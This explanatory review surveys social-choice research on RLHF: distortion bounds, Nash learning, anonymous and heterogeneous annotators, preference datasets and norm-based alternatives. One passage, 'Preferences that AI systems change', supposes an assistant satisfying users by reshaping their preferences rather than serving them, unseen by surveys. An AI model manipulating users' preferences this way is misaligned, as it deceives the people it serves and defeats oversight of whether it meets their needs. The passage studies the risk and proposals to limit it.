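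An obvious method does much worse than the best one. It estimates each person's utility difference from their answers, keeps the estimates between −1 and 1, and averages them. If someone's true difference is 1, their estimate will sometimes be too low but never too high, so the average is biased, and adding more people doesn't remove the bias. The number of repeats this method needs is proportional to 1/Δ², so a gap Δ that is ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

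The better methods use a mathematical identity:

b(u(A) − u(B)) = the sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k

Here p^k is the chance that the person picks A k times in a row, so the researcher can estimate each term from runs of identical answers. One version picks a random, usually small, number of repeats for each person and gives longer runs extra weight to make up for their rarity. In a simulation with invented preferences, this version needed an average of 1 to 2.24 answers per person, though a few people needed to give many more.

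These results hold b fixed, but the number of repeats required rises steeply as b grows. In the lower bound, the error remaining after d repeats shrinks like tanh(b/4)^d / d. Each further repeat multiplies the exponential factor by 0.82 when b is 4.6, but by 0.987 when b is 10. In the lopsided population with b at 50, a person who mildly prefers A picks B about once in 150 answers, and only those rare answers distinguish them from someone who strongly prefers A. Nobody will give 150 independent answers to the same question. Existing data also fall far short. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user.

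### What the missing information costs

A method that cannot find the best option for certain may still find a fairly good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can get. In their setting there are m possible responses, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with parameter b. A method receives comparisons from an unlimited number of people and must produce one policy for everyone. They measure the method's distortion on whichever population makes it largest. Because distortion concerns the average over everyone, a method can score well and still serve a particular group badly.

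Their central result is a floor that applies to every method. If each person gives one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

This floor is about 2.3 when b is 4.6, 5 when b is 10, and 25 when b is 50. If people give several comparisons each, the floor still applies to any method that gives no more than an equal share (1/m) of the probability to a response that loses to every other response. RLHF meets this modest condition.

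The proof uses a population whose comparisons contain no information. A small minority values one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at a tiny amount. When b is 10, the minority can be 4.8% of people and the tiny amount 0.01. The minority nearly always picks the special response and the majority leans slightly against it, so it wins exactly half of its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly, so no method can find the special response except by luck. Yet its average welfare is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 for each of the others.

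The ratio of best to expected welfare depends on the number of responses. It is 4.8 with a hundred responses but falls to about 1.7 with two, where a random guess finds the special response half the time.

The floor comes from the shape of the logistic curve. As the utility difference grows, the chance of picking the better response rises steeply and then flattens, because it can't exceed 100%. Many slight preferences therefore add up to more votes than a few strong preferences with the same total utility. The floor equals the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1. If the curve were a straight line, this ratio would be 1 and pooled answers would reveal average welfare perfectly.

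### RLHF and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the floor exactly. It replaces the reward model with the game between candidate policies that Cai and colleagues describe. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any policy the developers allow, including the one with the highest average welfare. Since the highest-welfare policy wins no more than half of these comparisons, the shape of the curve limits how far ahead in welfare it can be, and this limit equals the floor. Gölz and colleagues show that the guarantee holds regardless of which pairs the annotators compare and how strongly the developers penalise drifting from the starting model.

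RLHF does worse. Without the penalty for drifting, it chooses the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons. Its distortion is then at least about b when b is large, and at most the floor squared, which is 25 when b is 10. The same bounds apply to chatbot leaderboards such as LM Arena's, which fit the same kind of model to visitors' votes.

With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in b. The proof uses three responses, X, Y and Z. For a numerical example, suppose b is 10. Nearly everyone values X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, but three people in 10,000 value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Z is by far the best response. However, the starting model almost never produces Z, and the penalty keeps it that way, so the choice is effectively between X and Y. X gives an average welfare of about 0.1 and Y only 0.0003. People who compared the two directly would pick X 73%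 of the time.

Now suppose that almost every pair in the training data includes Z, so X and Y are hardly ever compared directly. Both nearly always lose to Z, but because of its three supporters, Y wins about 3.5 times in 10,000, and X only 2.7 times. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, RLHF moves the assistant to Y, and the distortion is about 330. Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most 5 in the same situation. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any value of b.

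### The reply about mismatched data

The example depends on an odd mismatch, in which Z dominates the comparisons but is almost absent from the model's own output. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argued that this mismatch causes the exponential loss, not RLHF itself. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so this is partly a self-correction.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* studies a version of RLHF that clips rewards to keep extreme scores from dominating. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows in proportion to b × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of how much more common a response can be in the comparison data than in the starting model's output. If responses have the same distribution in both, distortion grows only in proportion to b, which is the best any method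 can do up to a constant factor. The paper's summary for general readers describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

This is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons on responses from the model they are about to train, because their data has little or no mismatch. It is less reassuring for those who reuse a public dataset of responses from other models. The reply also does not remove the floor. Even with perfectly matched data, both RLHF and Nash learning would choose the worse response for the lopsided population when b is 50, because A wins the only comparison.

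### Worst cases and likely preferences

These bounds all describe the worst-case population, which need not resemble any real one. The population used to prove the floor has a small group that cares a great deal about one response and a large majority that is nearly indifferent. A feature that only blind users need could create a similar divide. But the proof also requires the population to split evenly on every pair of responses, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

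The bounds also depend heavily on b. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a person might pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. This implies a b of about 4.6 and a floor of 2.34, so Nash learning would achieve at least 43% of the best average welfare. They call this quite a reasonable worst case, but the 1% is an illustration, and the guarantee weakens if people are more consistent. When b is 50, the lopsided population has a distortion of 1.94, which is far below the worst case of 25 but still poor, because the assistant delivers only about half the achievable welfare.

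In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer, and calculated how RLHF-style scoring would rank the answers. For 306 questions (20%), the ranking depended on which answers annotators compared most often. The top answer changed for 136 questions (about 9%). Average welfare doesn't depend on which answers annotators compare, so whenever the ranking changed, at least one version must have failed to order the answers by average welfare.

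In one question, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When every pair of answers was compared equally often, RLHF-style scoring ranked the second most negative answer first, although each political group ranked it second or third. The answer with the highest average welfare was "not at all likely", the top choice of Republicans.

This evidence is closer to real preferences than any of the proofs, but it has two weaknesses. To estimate utilities, the researchers had to treat everyone with the same political leaning as one type of person, which hides the differences that anonymous answers cannot reveal. The survey also asked people about their own next car, whereas an assistant chooses responses for everyone. The 20% is best read as a sign that the problem also occurs outside contrived examples.

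A lower average is not always a worse outcome, either. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average welfare of 1.33, because each is worth 4 to one group and nothing to the other two. Medium summaries are worth 1 to everybody. RLHF-style scoring gives medium summaries the highest score by a narrow margin. Shirali and colleagues treat this as a failure, which they call "mediocrity promotion", but someone who cares about equality might call it a success.

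### What information about annotators buys

Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about the annotators, nobody can learn the ranking of responses by average welfare, even with only two responses and two types of people. The result covers every continuous model of choice, so replacing Bradley-Terry with another such model would not help. They also explain why average welfare is the natural target for this kind of data. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't affect that person's choices, but it can change who counts as worst off, and therefore which response is best under a rule that protects the worst-off person. The ranking by average welfare stays the same because the average changes by the same amount for every response.

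If a model has pairs of labels known to come from the same person, it can estimate how much utility differences vary across the population, even when the two labels concern different prompts. A company would only have to keep annotator codes in its data. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common variant of RLHF that trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO treats the population as one average person, and the correction adds a term for the spread around that average. In a small simulation with three invented types of people, the correction moved the policy towards the responses with the highest average welfare. It is an approximation and should work best when people differ moderately.

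Exact learning becomes possible with much richer data. Suppose a representative of every type labels every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they all agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are e raised to the sum of everyone's utility differences, each multiplied by b. This sum has the same sign as the average utility difference, so a unanimous vote is more likely to favor the response with the higher average utility.

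The drawback is that this method discards most comparisons. Suppose the lopsided population is represented by five people, three who slightly prefer A and two who strongly prefer B. When b is 10, they agree unanimously about 2% of the time, almost always on B, the correct choice. When b is 50, they agree about three times in ten million. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the assistant directly on such labels and is guaranteed to find the right policy eventually must discard every pair on which the types disagree.

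The researchers tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, with three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Scores from an ordinary reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and the new method raised this to 93.9%. For the trained assistant, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers sampled the simulated annotators repeatedly until all three agreed, which would be expensive with people. As a more practical route, they suggest that developers who can identify the types train a separate reward model for each one, average the scores, and relabel the data with the result.

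Other proposals collect different data from annotators. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that comparisons among three responses are necessary when the differences between people are unobserved. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues showed in 2026 that response times can make the population's average preference identifiable again, even if the annotators stay anonymous. Their model treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence, in which a strong preference tends to produce a quick answer. Response times could help where repeated questions fail, because someone who picks A every time still tends to answer faster when they prefer it more strongly. The method requires that speed reflect the strength of a preference rather than how quickly the person reads or how eager they are to finish.

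### The sign estimator

Developers who cannot collect new data could instead make an assumption about the population. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that preferences are symmetric around the average, so for every person who values response A more than average by some amount, another values it less by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average welfare. This assumption holds in standard economic models where preferences follow a bell curve.

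Even under symmetry, ordinary RLHF can give wrong results, because it fits a single set of scores to the percentages in the data, and no single set can reproduce them for a mixed population. Aouad and colleagues show that, when the differences between responses follow a bell curve, RLHF in effect weights each person by the variance of their answers. Someone who picks A half the time has a variance of 0.25, while someone who picks A 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, so the people who are surest of what they want count least. The sign estimator instead finds scores that put the chosen response ahead in as many comparisons as possible, without fitting the percentages. To use it, developers only have to change the formula that measures errors during training.

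The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 digital twins, which are language models that answer as particular real people would, so the reported gains are only as reliable as the twins. The twins compared 43,834 pairs of responses. Each twin's utilities were a long list of weights. The researchers measured the angle between the estimated average list and the true one, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The sign estimator reduced this angle from 63° to 41°. The share of pairs on which the estimate ranked the wrong response higher fell from 12% or 13% to about 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that tracked which respondent gave each answer and sorted respondents into two, three or five clusters.

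Preferences in this test were not exactly symmetric, which suggests that the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. But the twins disagreed little: two typical twins differed by only 10 percentage points in their chance of picking a given response. The lopsided population is a harder case. The average person there values A 0.34 less than B, and around this average 60% of people deviate by 0.44 in A's favour and 40% by 0.66 in B's. When b is 50, the sign estimator follows the majority and chooses A, just as RLHF does. A developer with anonymous data cannot check whether the population is symmetric enough.

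### One model out of many possible ones

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how anonymous RLHF uses its limited information, using a model with weighted features and recorded human choices. In their framework, a list of numbers (a parameter vector) determines how an AI model chooses between any two options, and different vectors help and harm different people. Apart from extreme cases that an AI model can only approach, every achievable pattern of effects on people's welfare corresponds to exactly one relevant vector. A single AI model could therefore in principle implement any feasible compromise, including the one with the highest average welfare.

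Pooled labels lead to just one of these vectors. If the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, its effect on everyone's welfare is the same as if it copied a randomly chosen annotator's answer to each question. For the lopsided population with b at 50, this means giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Average welfare is then about 0.50 and the distortion 1.4, which is better than always giving A. The population of identical people produces the same labels and so gets the same model, although it would be better off with A every time.

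Copying a random annotator has the advantage that nobody gains by lying, provided annotators always pick the option they prefer. But in the worst case the distortion has no limit, because a small group may lose a great deal from a choice that the majority barely cares about. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this pattern generally does not arise in their four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in how strongly they held them. They disagreed about direction in the trolley problems and the language model responses, but the loss of average welfare was still limited. This is the most direct evidence so far that the worst cases are unusual, though the datasets cover only four kinds of decision and describe each option by at most 20 features.

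Some of the harm is again not visible in averages. Among 2,387 annotators of language model responses, some were worse off under RLHF, and even under the policy with the highest average welfare, than if the system had tossed a coin for every decision. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to set a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall, by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. Stricter floors lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences made everyone else worse off. To set such a floor, a developer needs an estimate of each person's preferences, which the researchers could produce only because their datasets recorded who made each choice.

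## What has been measured about how people disagree

Developers cannot work out from theory whether real people resemble the lopsided population, two firm camps or a crowd of waverers, so someone has to ask people. Most researchers who compared language models with whole societies relied on existing opinion surveys, which cover topics such as religion or national pride, not chatbots. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to choose between chatbot responses.

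### Fifteen thousand people and sixty prompts

The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race. Every participant saw 20 prompts from a pool of 60 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or help with a wedding toast, and picked their favourite of four responses to each prompt.

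A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the responses. One of the four was its default answer. To get the other three, the researchers asked the model for answers that differed along a dimension of values, then chose by hand one answer from each end and a balanced one. About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, environmental protection, a say in public decisions). These two dimensions had divided people most in an exploratory study with about 200 people per country.

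A participant's score on a dimension is the average of their choices, with 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the opposite end. Choices of the default answer do not count. In every country the scores form a single peak near 0.5 with a wide spread, and many people fall into each of the four combinations of values. The countries' scores look much alike, although the same dimensions clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday requests bring out fewer national differences than questions about God or abortion. A model that gives each country one typical preference would have left out most of the disagreement in this survey.

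The spread is hard to interpret because each score rests on few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions together, so roughly seven on each if the researchers divided them evenly. Someone who doesn't care about these values and picks among the three responses at random has an expected score of 0.5, but after seven choices about a quarter of such people would score below 0.3 or above 0.7. A population of people choosing at random would therefore also produce a single peak at 0.5 and a wide spread. To distinguish them from people with firm values, researchers could score each person separately on two halves of their prompts and check whether the scores agree.

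The set-up also encouraged disagreement, since the researchers looked for responses that were clearly distinct and equally plausible. The survey shows how people divide when they see a plain difference in values, but not how often an assistant's ordinary replies divide them.

### What 41% means

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response leaned towards one end of the dimension compared with the balanced response. Its judgements agreed with the researchers' hand labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

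According to Zhang and colleagues, the English responses align with only 41% of human preference scores. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one dimension. This method can overstate the match, because a person who scores 1 on both dimensions counts as matched even if no model scores that high. Random error in the human scores also raises or lowers the figure, depending on people's true preferences.

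The difference between people's average choice and the models' is stronger evidence. People chose close to the balanced response on average, while the models leaned clearly to one side. But these models are now several generations old (one was Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so the 41% figure applies to assistants from early 2025.

### Four versions of the same answer

The models' lean does more than serve some users badly. It also spoils the data that researchers would need to discover the disagreement.

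Developers usually draw the candidate responses for a preference dataset independently from one or more models. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model hardly ever mentions faith, both groups choose among four secular responses, and their choices show only which length or tone they prefer. Repeated questions and annotator codes, which help with anonymous answers, don't help here because nobody compared a religious response with a secular one. Realistic models are scarce partly because a team can recruit a diverse group of people, collect thousands of choices, and still find little trace of their differing values.

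The researchers checked how often a set of four responses contained at least one that expressed a given value. Averaged over the models, 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% a survival response. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. An annotator would then have to read about 23 responses to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably increase these shares, because it changed the wording more than the values.

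Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes similar ones less likely to appear alongside it. They ask one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, without naming any values. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%. When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, four independent responses from GPT-4o all agreed immediately and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new method, one response praised taking a break and another suggested spending just five minutes on the task first.

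To test whether the candidates affect what a model can learn, the researchers took the prompts from PRISM, the older conversation dataset, and replaced the human annotators with a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one value. They then trained language models on the judge's choices. If the training works, the trained model should express the value more often than the original model. The table gives the results for the smaller of two Llama models, trained with DPO. A figure of 50% means the training made no difference.

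| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, negatively correlated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Using responses from 21 models helped little because they all leaned the same way. Other training methods showed a similar pattern, although the gains for secular-rational values were often small. This is strong evidence that independent responses can hide a preference, since even a judge with one consistent value could not teach that value through them. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge, because they tested it on only two dimensions and real people are less consistent than the judge.

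Negatively correlated sampling may also have a drawback. Oko and colleagues showed that RLHF can do much worse when the responses people compare differ from those the starting model usually produces, and this kind of sampling is designed to create such a difference. Developers may have to choose between data that matches their model and data that reveals disagreement.

### The comparisons available to modellers

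Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment. A data-labelling company recruited the annotators separately from the YouGov survey, in the same five countries. The table compares Community Alignment with PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
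| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 people in 2 countries | 2,215 people in 5 countries |

The number of annotators per prompt matters most for modelling a divided population. In PRISM, only one person judged each set of responses, so the data can't show two people disagreeing about the same set. In Community Alignment, more than one person judged the same responses for a few thousand prompts. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons, which can help separate differences in values from differences in taste.

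Even the balanced subsets do not represent whole populations. Among the American annotators, 77% had completed a degree or other post-secondary education, and only 8% had gone no further than secondary school. All annotators needed some English to read the instructions. Those over 55 struggled with the software enough to need help by video call.

The choice of topics also limits the dataset. The researchers had a model draft the shared prompts and told it to avoid subjects including politics, health, misinformation and human rights. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but each of those prompts normally got only its writer's judgment. The dataset therefore has the least overlap between annotators on the topics where people probably disagree most.

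### Age, ethnicity and politics

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, looked for disagreement in how groups rank whole AI models. In their HUMAINE project, 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom each chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. Participants then said which model was better overall and on four narrower criteria, or declared a tie. The researchers scored 28 AI models using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and adjusts each score for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics.

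Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For instance, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In the United Kingdom it fell from second to tenth.

Ranks are a rough measure because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and a tiny change in preference can move such a model several places. This affects all three comparisons, though, so it doesn't obviously explain why the differences were largest for age. A more serious problem is that participants picked their own topics, so older and younger people may value the same qualities but ask for different things. The averages also hide disagreement within each age group, and they do not show how many clusters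 would describe the raters or how much of a person's attitudes their demographics explain.

When Petrova and colleagues asked people which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% when the question was which model was better overall. A typical conversation gives people little reason to prefer one model to another on safety. Free conversation is therefore a poor way to learn people's preferences on a subject that especially interests alignment researchers.

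### What the datasets leave out

Most countries are missing from these datasets or have few participants. Community Alignment covers five countries and HUMAINE covers two. PRISM has 1,500 participants in 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, which is far too few to estimate a national distribution.

There is also little data on how strongly people hold their preferences. PRISM's ratings give some information about strength, but comparing them between people requires the usual assumption that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to infer strength from choices alone. Ordinary DPO uses one fixed number for how sharply choices respond to differences in quality, while MixDPO lets this number vary between comparisons and learns its distribution. The learned distribution stayed wider for PRISM and Community Alignment than for an older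 Anthropic dataset with 115 annotators, as one would expect if more varied annotators differ more in strength. But the method assumes that everyone shares one notion of quality and differs only in how strongly they respond to it, so it could mistake a minority's opposite preferences for weak ones. It also does not show who cares most, because the number is tied to comparisons rather than people.

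All these datasets concern what a chatbot writes. None covers what an AI agent should do when it can spend a user's money, cancel a contract or report a crime. People may accept blunt answers from a system but not allow it to act bluntly on their behalf, so their preferences about replies may not reliably predict their preferences about actions.

The annotators also judge responses as users, but an assistant's behaviour affects other people too. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a survey in which most people say they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories. The answers may accurately reflect what readers would enjoy, but the survey leaves out the writers, and the readers themselves might object if asked whether such a model should exist.

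### Whether there is anything fixed to measure

Better surveys could fill most of these gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people may not have the kind of preferences a utility function describes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the claim that preferences are incomplete. Suppose someone can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If the options were equally good, a small bonus would make one preferable, but someone who cannot compare freedom with security will still have no preference after being offered an extra hundred euros. A utility function cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are always either equal or unequal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in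 which people showed incomplete preferences.

Plenty of evidence suggests that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often when someone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews classic experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate but turned against it when they heard the equivalent death rate. Preferences can also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The results of a preference survey therefore depend partly on how the researchers phrased the questions.

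Preferences don't fully capture people's values because they leave out the reasons. A ranking shows that someone puts A above B but not why, so it gives little guidance about a new option C. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Annotators' choices often reveal even less. When a developer asks which response is more helpful, annotators judge only helpfulness, and they may not want the more helpful response to every request.

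Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from these premises that preferences are evidence about what people value and should not be the target of alignment. They add that alignment for a whole society would require comparing incomplete preferences between people, which is even harder than comparing them within one person.

The premises are plausible, but they count against some measurements more than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. Many of the 60 prompts in the YouGov survey are of this sort. The objection is strongest in cases the surveys avoided, such as grave moral choices, so there is almost no data for it to undermine.

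The conclusion is also about what AI systems should aim at, whereas Miller asked what would happen among people and AI systems with conflicting goals. People vote, complain or switch to another assistant based on the preferences they have at the time, even if they formed them a minute earlier for bad reasons. A model that predicts such behaviour must describe those preferences, whether or not an AI system ought to satisfy them.

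### Preferences that AI systems change

Changing preferences are a harder problem for prediction, because the AI system may cause the change. One of the six people who valued a direct medical answer at 6 points and a cautious one at 4 might, after a year with a cautious assistant, value the direct answer at 3 and the cautious one at 7. The assistant's cautious replies were the worse choice by this person's original utilities but the better choice by the new ones. An assistant that aims to satisfy users can succeed by serving their preferences or by changing them, and a satisfaction survey at the end of the year would not show which had happened.

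Social media studies provide some evidence that software has such effects. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the news feed shifted the emotions people expressed in their own posts. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher well-being. Neither study involved a chatbot, so they do not show how far an assistant would change what people want from it.

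Even perfect measurement would not settle which preferences count. Kanwal and Tran summarise work by Carroll and colleagues, who showed that common training methods implicitly make this choice. Recommender systems favour what people want at the moment, while RLHF favours how they judge an interaction afterwards. A cautious alternative is to allow a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to hold. That rules out manipulation, but almost any useful action looks bad under some set of preferences, so the assistant would often have to do nothing.

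### Norms instead of preferences

If people's preferences are incomplete, unstable and open to influence, researchers could model the rules that let people live together anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that the affected people negotiate for each role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user within limits that protect everyone else. They argue that people can agree on such limits more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes, and that the limits don't depend on AI companies being unusually benevolent. When people can't agree and the stakes for outsiders are low, each group can use its own system.

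Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing … quilt*, reject the assumption that reasonable people would agree if they had enough time and information. They treat disagreement as permanent and ask how societies keep it from turning into destructive conflict. Traffic laws, for example, let strangers share a road even though they are going to different places. The paper recommends that AI systems respond to their context and adapt constantly to feedback, that communities shape the norms of the systems they use, and that many overlapping authorities govern AI instead of one. A comedy-writing assistant could then make a rude joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant.

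Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that negotiated norms may endorse harmful values if the parties hold them. For example, where people consider bribery normal, a local agreement might let assistants help with it. Kazeev and Phan would therefore require every system to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and allow variation only above this minimum. But people also disagree about what belongs in the minimum and who may set it.

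To build a realistic model with the norm-based approach, a modeller still needs to know what people want and how strongly. Suppose the ten people with the shared assistant agree that it should ask users how direct to be before it answers a medical question. The four no longer get frightening answers, and the six only have to put up with one more question. Whether the six accept this norm, and keep to it, depends on how much the question annoys them. The difference is that the model derives outcomes from a negotiation with rules and penalties instead of from an average of those preferences.

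Existing work of this kind offers little to build on. Edelman and colleagues propose models that represent values together with the reasons and social norms behind them, but they describe this approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

### What a fuller model costs in data

The objection does not make modelling impossible. For incomplete preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several formal tools, including utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers. If a person values the direct reply at between 4 and 7 and the cautious one at between 5 and 6, the ranges overlap and the model predicts no preference. Researchers must then estimate two numbers per reply instead of one. The survey also needs an "I can't compare these" option and a follow-up question with one reply slightly improved, to distinguish replies the person can't compare from replies they value equally.

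For constructed preferences, the same authors suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by several separate values, weighs these values against one another in a way that depends on the context, and then decides. With five values and one fixed set of weights, a researcher must estimate five weights for each person. If the weights differ across ten contexts, the researcher must estimate 50, but each participant in the YouGov survey gave only 20 answers. The researcher would have to also use answers from similar people, again assuming that members of a group are alike.

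Kanwal and Tran sketch a model for preferences that change. It treats them as part of a situation that develops over time:

(world, preferences, beliefs) at time t + 1 ~ P( · | world, preferences, beliefs, AI action, presentation at time t)

In the model, the state of the world and a person's preferences and beliefs at the next step depend on the current ones, on what the AI system does, on how it presents its options, and partly on chance. Preferences and beliefs are hidden, so the modeller must infer them from behaviour and language. Kanwal and Tran would also restrict how the system may influence people. For example, it should not set someone's short-term wants against their deeper values, and the person should later endorse the path they took. That endorsement is weak evidence by itself because the system may have produced it, so they add limits on manipulation.

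The YouGov participants made about 300,000 choices. Asking every question twice would help to distinguish people who are unsure from people with firm views, using a second wording would show the effect of framing, and repeating the survey at a later date would show whether answers change. Doing all three would multiply the number of choices by eight, to about 2.4 million, and would still cover only five countries and 60 prompts. To learn whether the assistant had caused any change, researchers would also have to assign people at random to different assistants, or to none, and follow the same people for months. Community Alignment contains two rounds of data collected about five months apart, but the purpose of the second was to recruit people from groups that the first had missed.

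## Whether results for a few groups hold for many

A modeller who cannot collect millions of extra answers can sort people into a few groups and treat each group as one person. Michael guessed on the EA Forum that work on a small number of groups might generalise to many, which raises three questions. The first is whether a theorem about two groups stays true for a thousand. The second is whether, if it does, anyone could collect the data the method would then need. The third is whether real people fall into a handful of groups anyway, in which case the first two questions would hardly matter.

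Counterexamples with a few groups extend to many groups with almost no extra work. Suppose 98 tiny groups, together making up 1% of the population, join the two groups in the lopsided population. RLHF still picks the worse response when people choose very consistently, whatever the new groups want. Guarantees that a method treats every group well are harder to extend, because they must also hold for each added group.

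### Serving the worst-off group

An early method of this kind came from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. It gives each group its own reward function and trains the assistant to serve the worst-off group as well as possible. If F_u(π) is the average score that policy π earns from group u, the method looks for the policy that achieves the highest value of

(the lowest F_u(π) of any group) − (a penalty for drifting from the starting model)

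For the ten people with the shared assistant, and without the penalty, the solution is to give the direct reply 40% of the time and the cautious reply 60% of the time. The six and the four then get 4.8 points each. Always giving the cautious reply would raise average welfare to 5.6 points but leave the six with only 4 each. This again assumes that everyone's points are on a common scale, which comparisons alone do not provide.

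This objective does not depend on the size of a group. Suppose an eleventh person joins who values a refusal at 5 points and any other reply at 0. If this person counts as a group, the best policy now refuses 51% of the time, and everybody gets about 2.6 points. The result would be the same with one such person among a million. Adding a group can never raise the lowest score and may lower it sharply, so an experiment with two groups is a poor guide to how the rule would work with two hundred.

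Chakraborty and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for ordinary RLHF. A single reward model averages the groups' choices, so compared with a model trained for it alone, a group loses at least

constant × d × (1 − s)

where s is the group's share and d measures how unusual its preferences are. Small groups with unusual preferences face the largest guaranteed loss.

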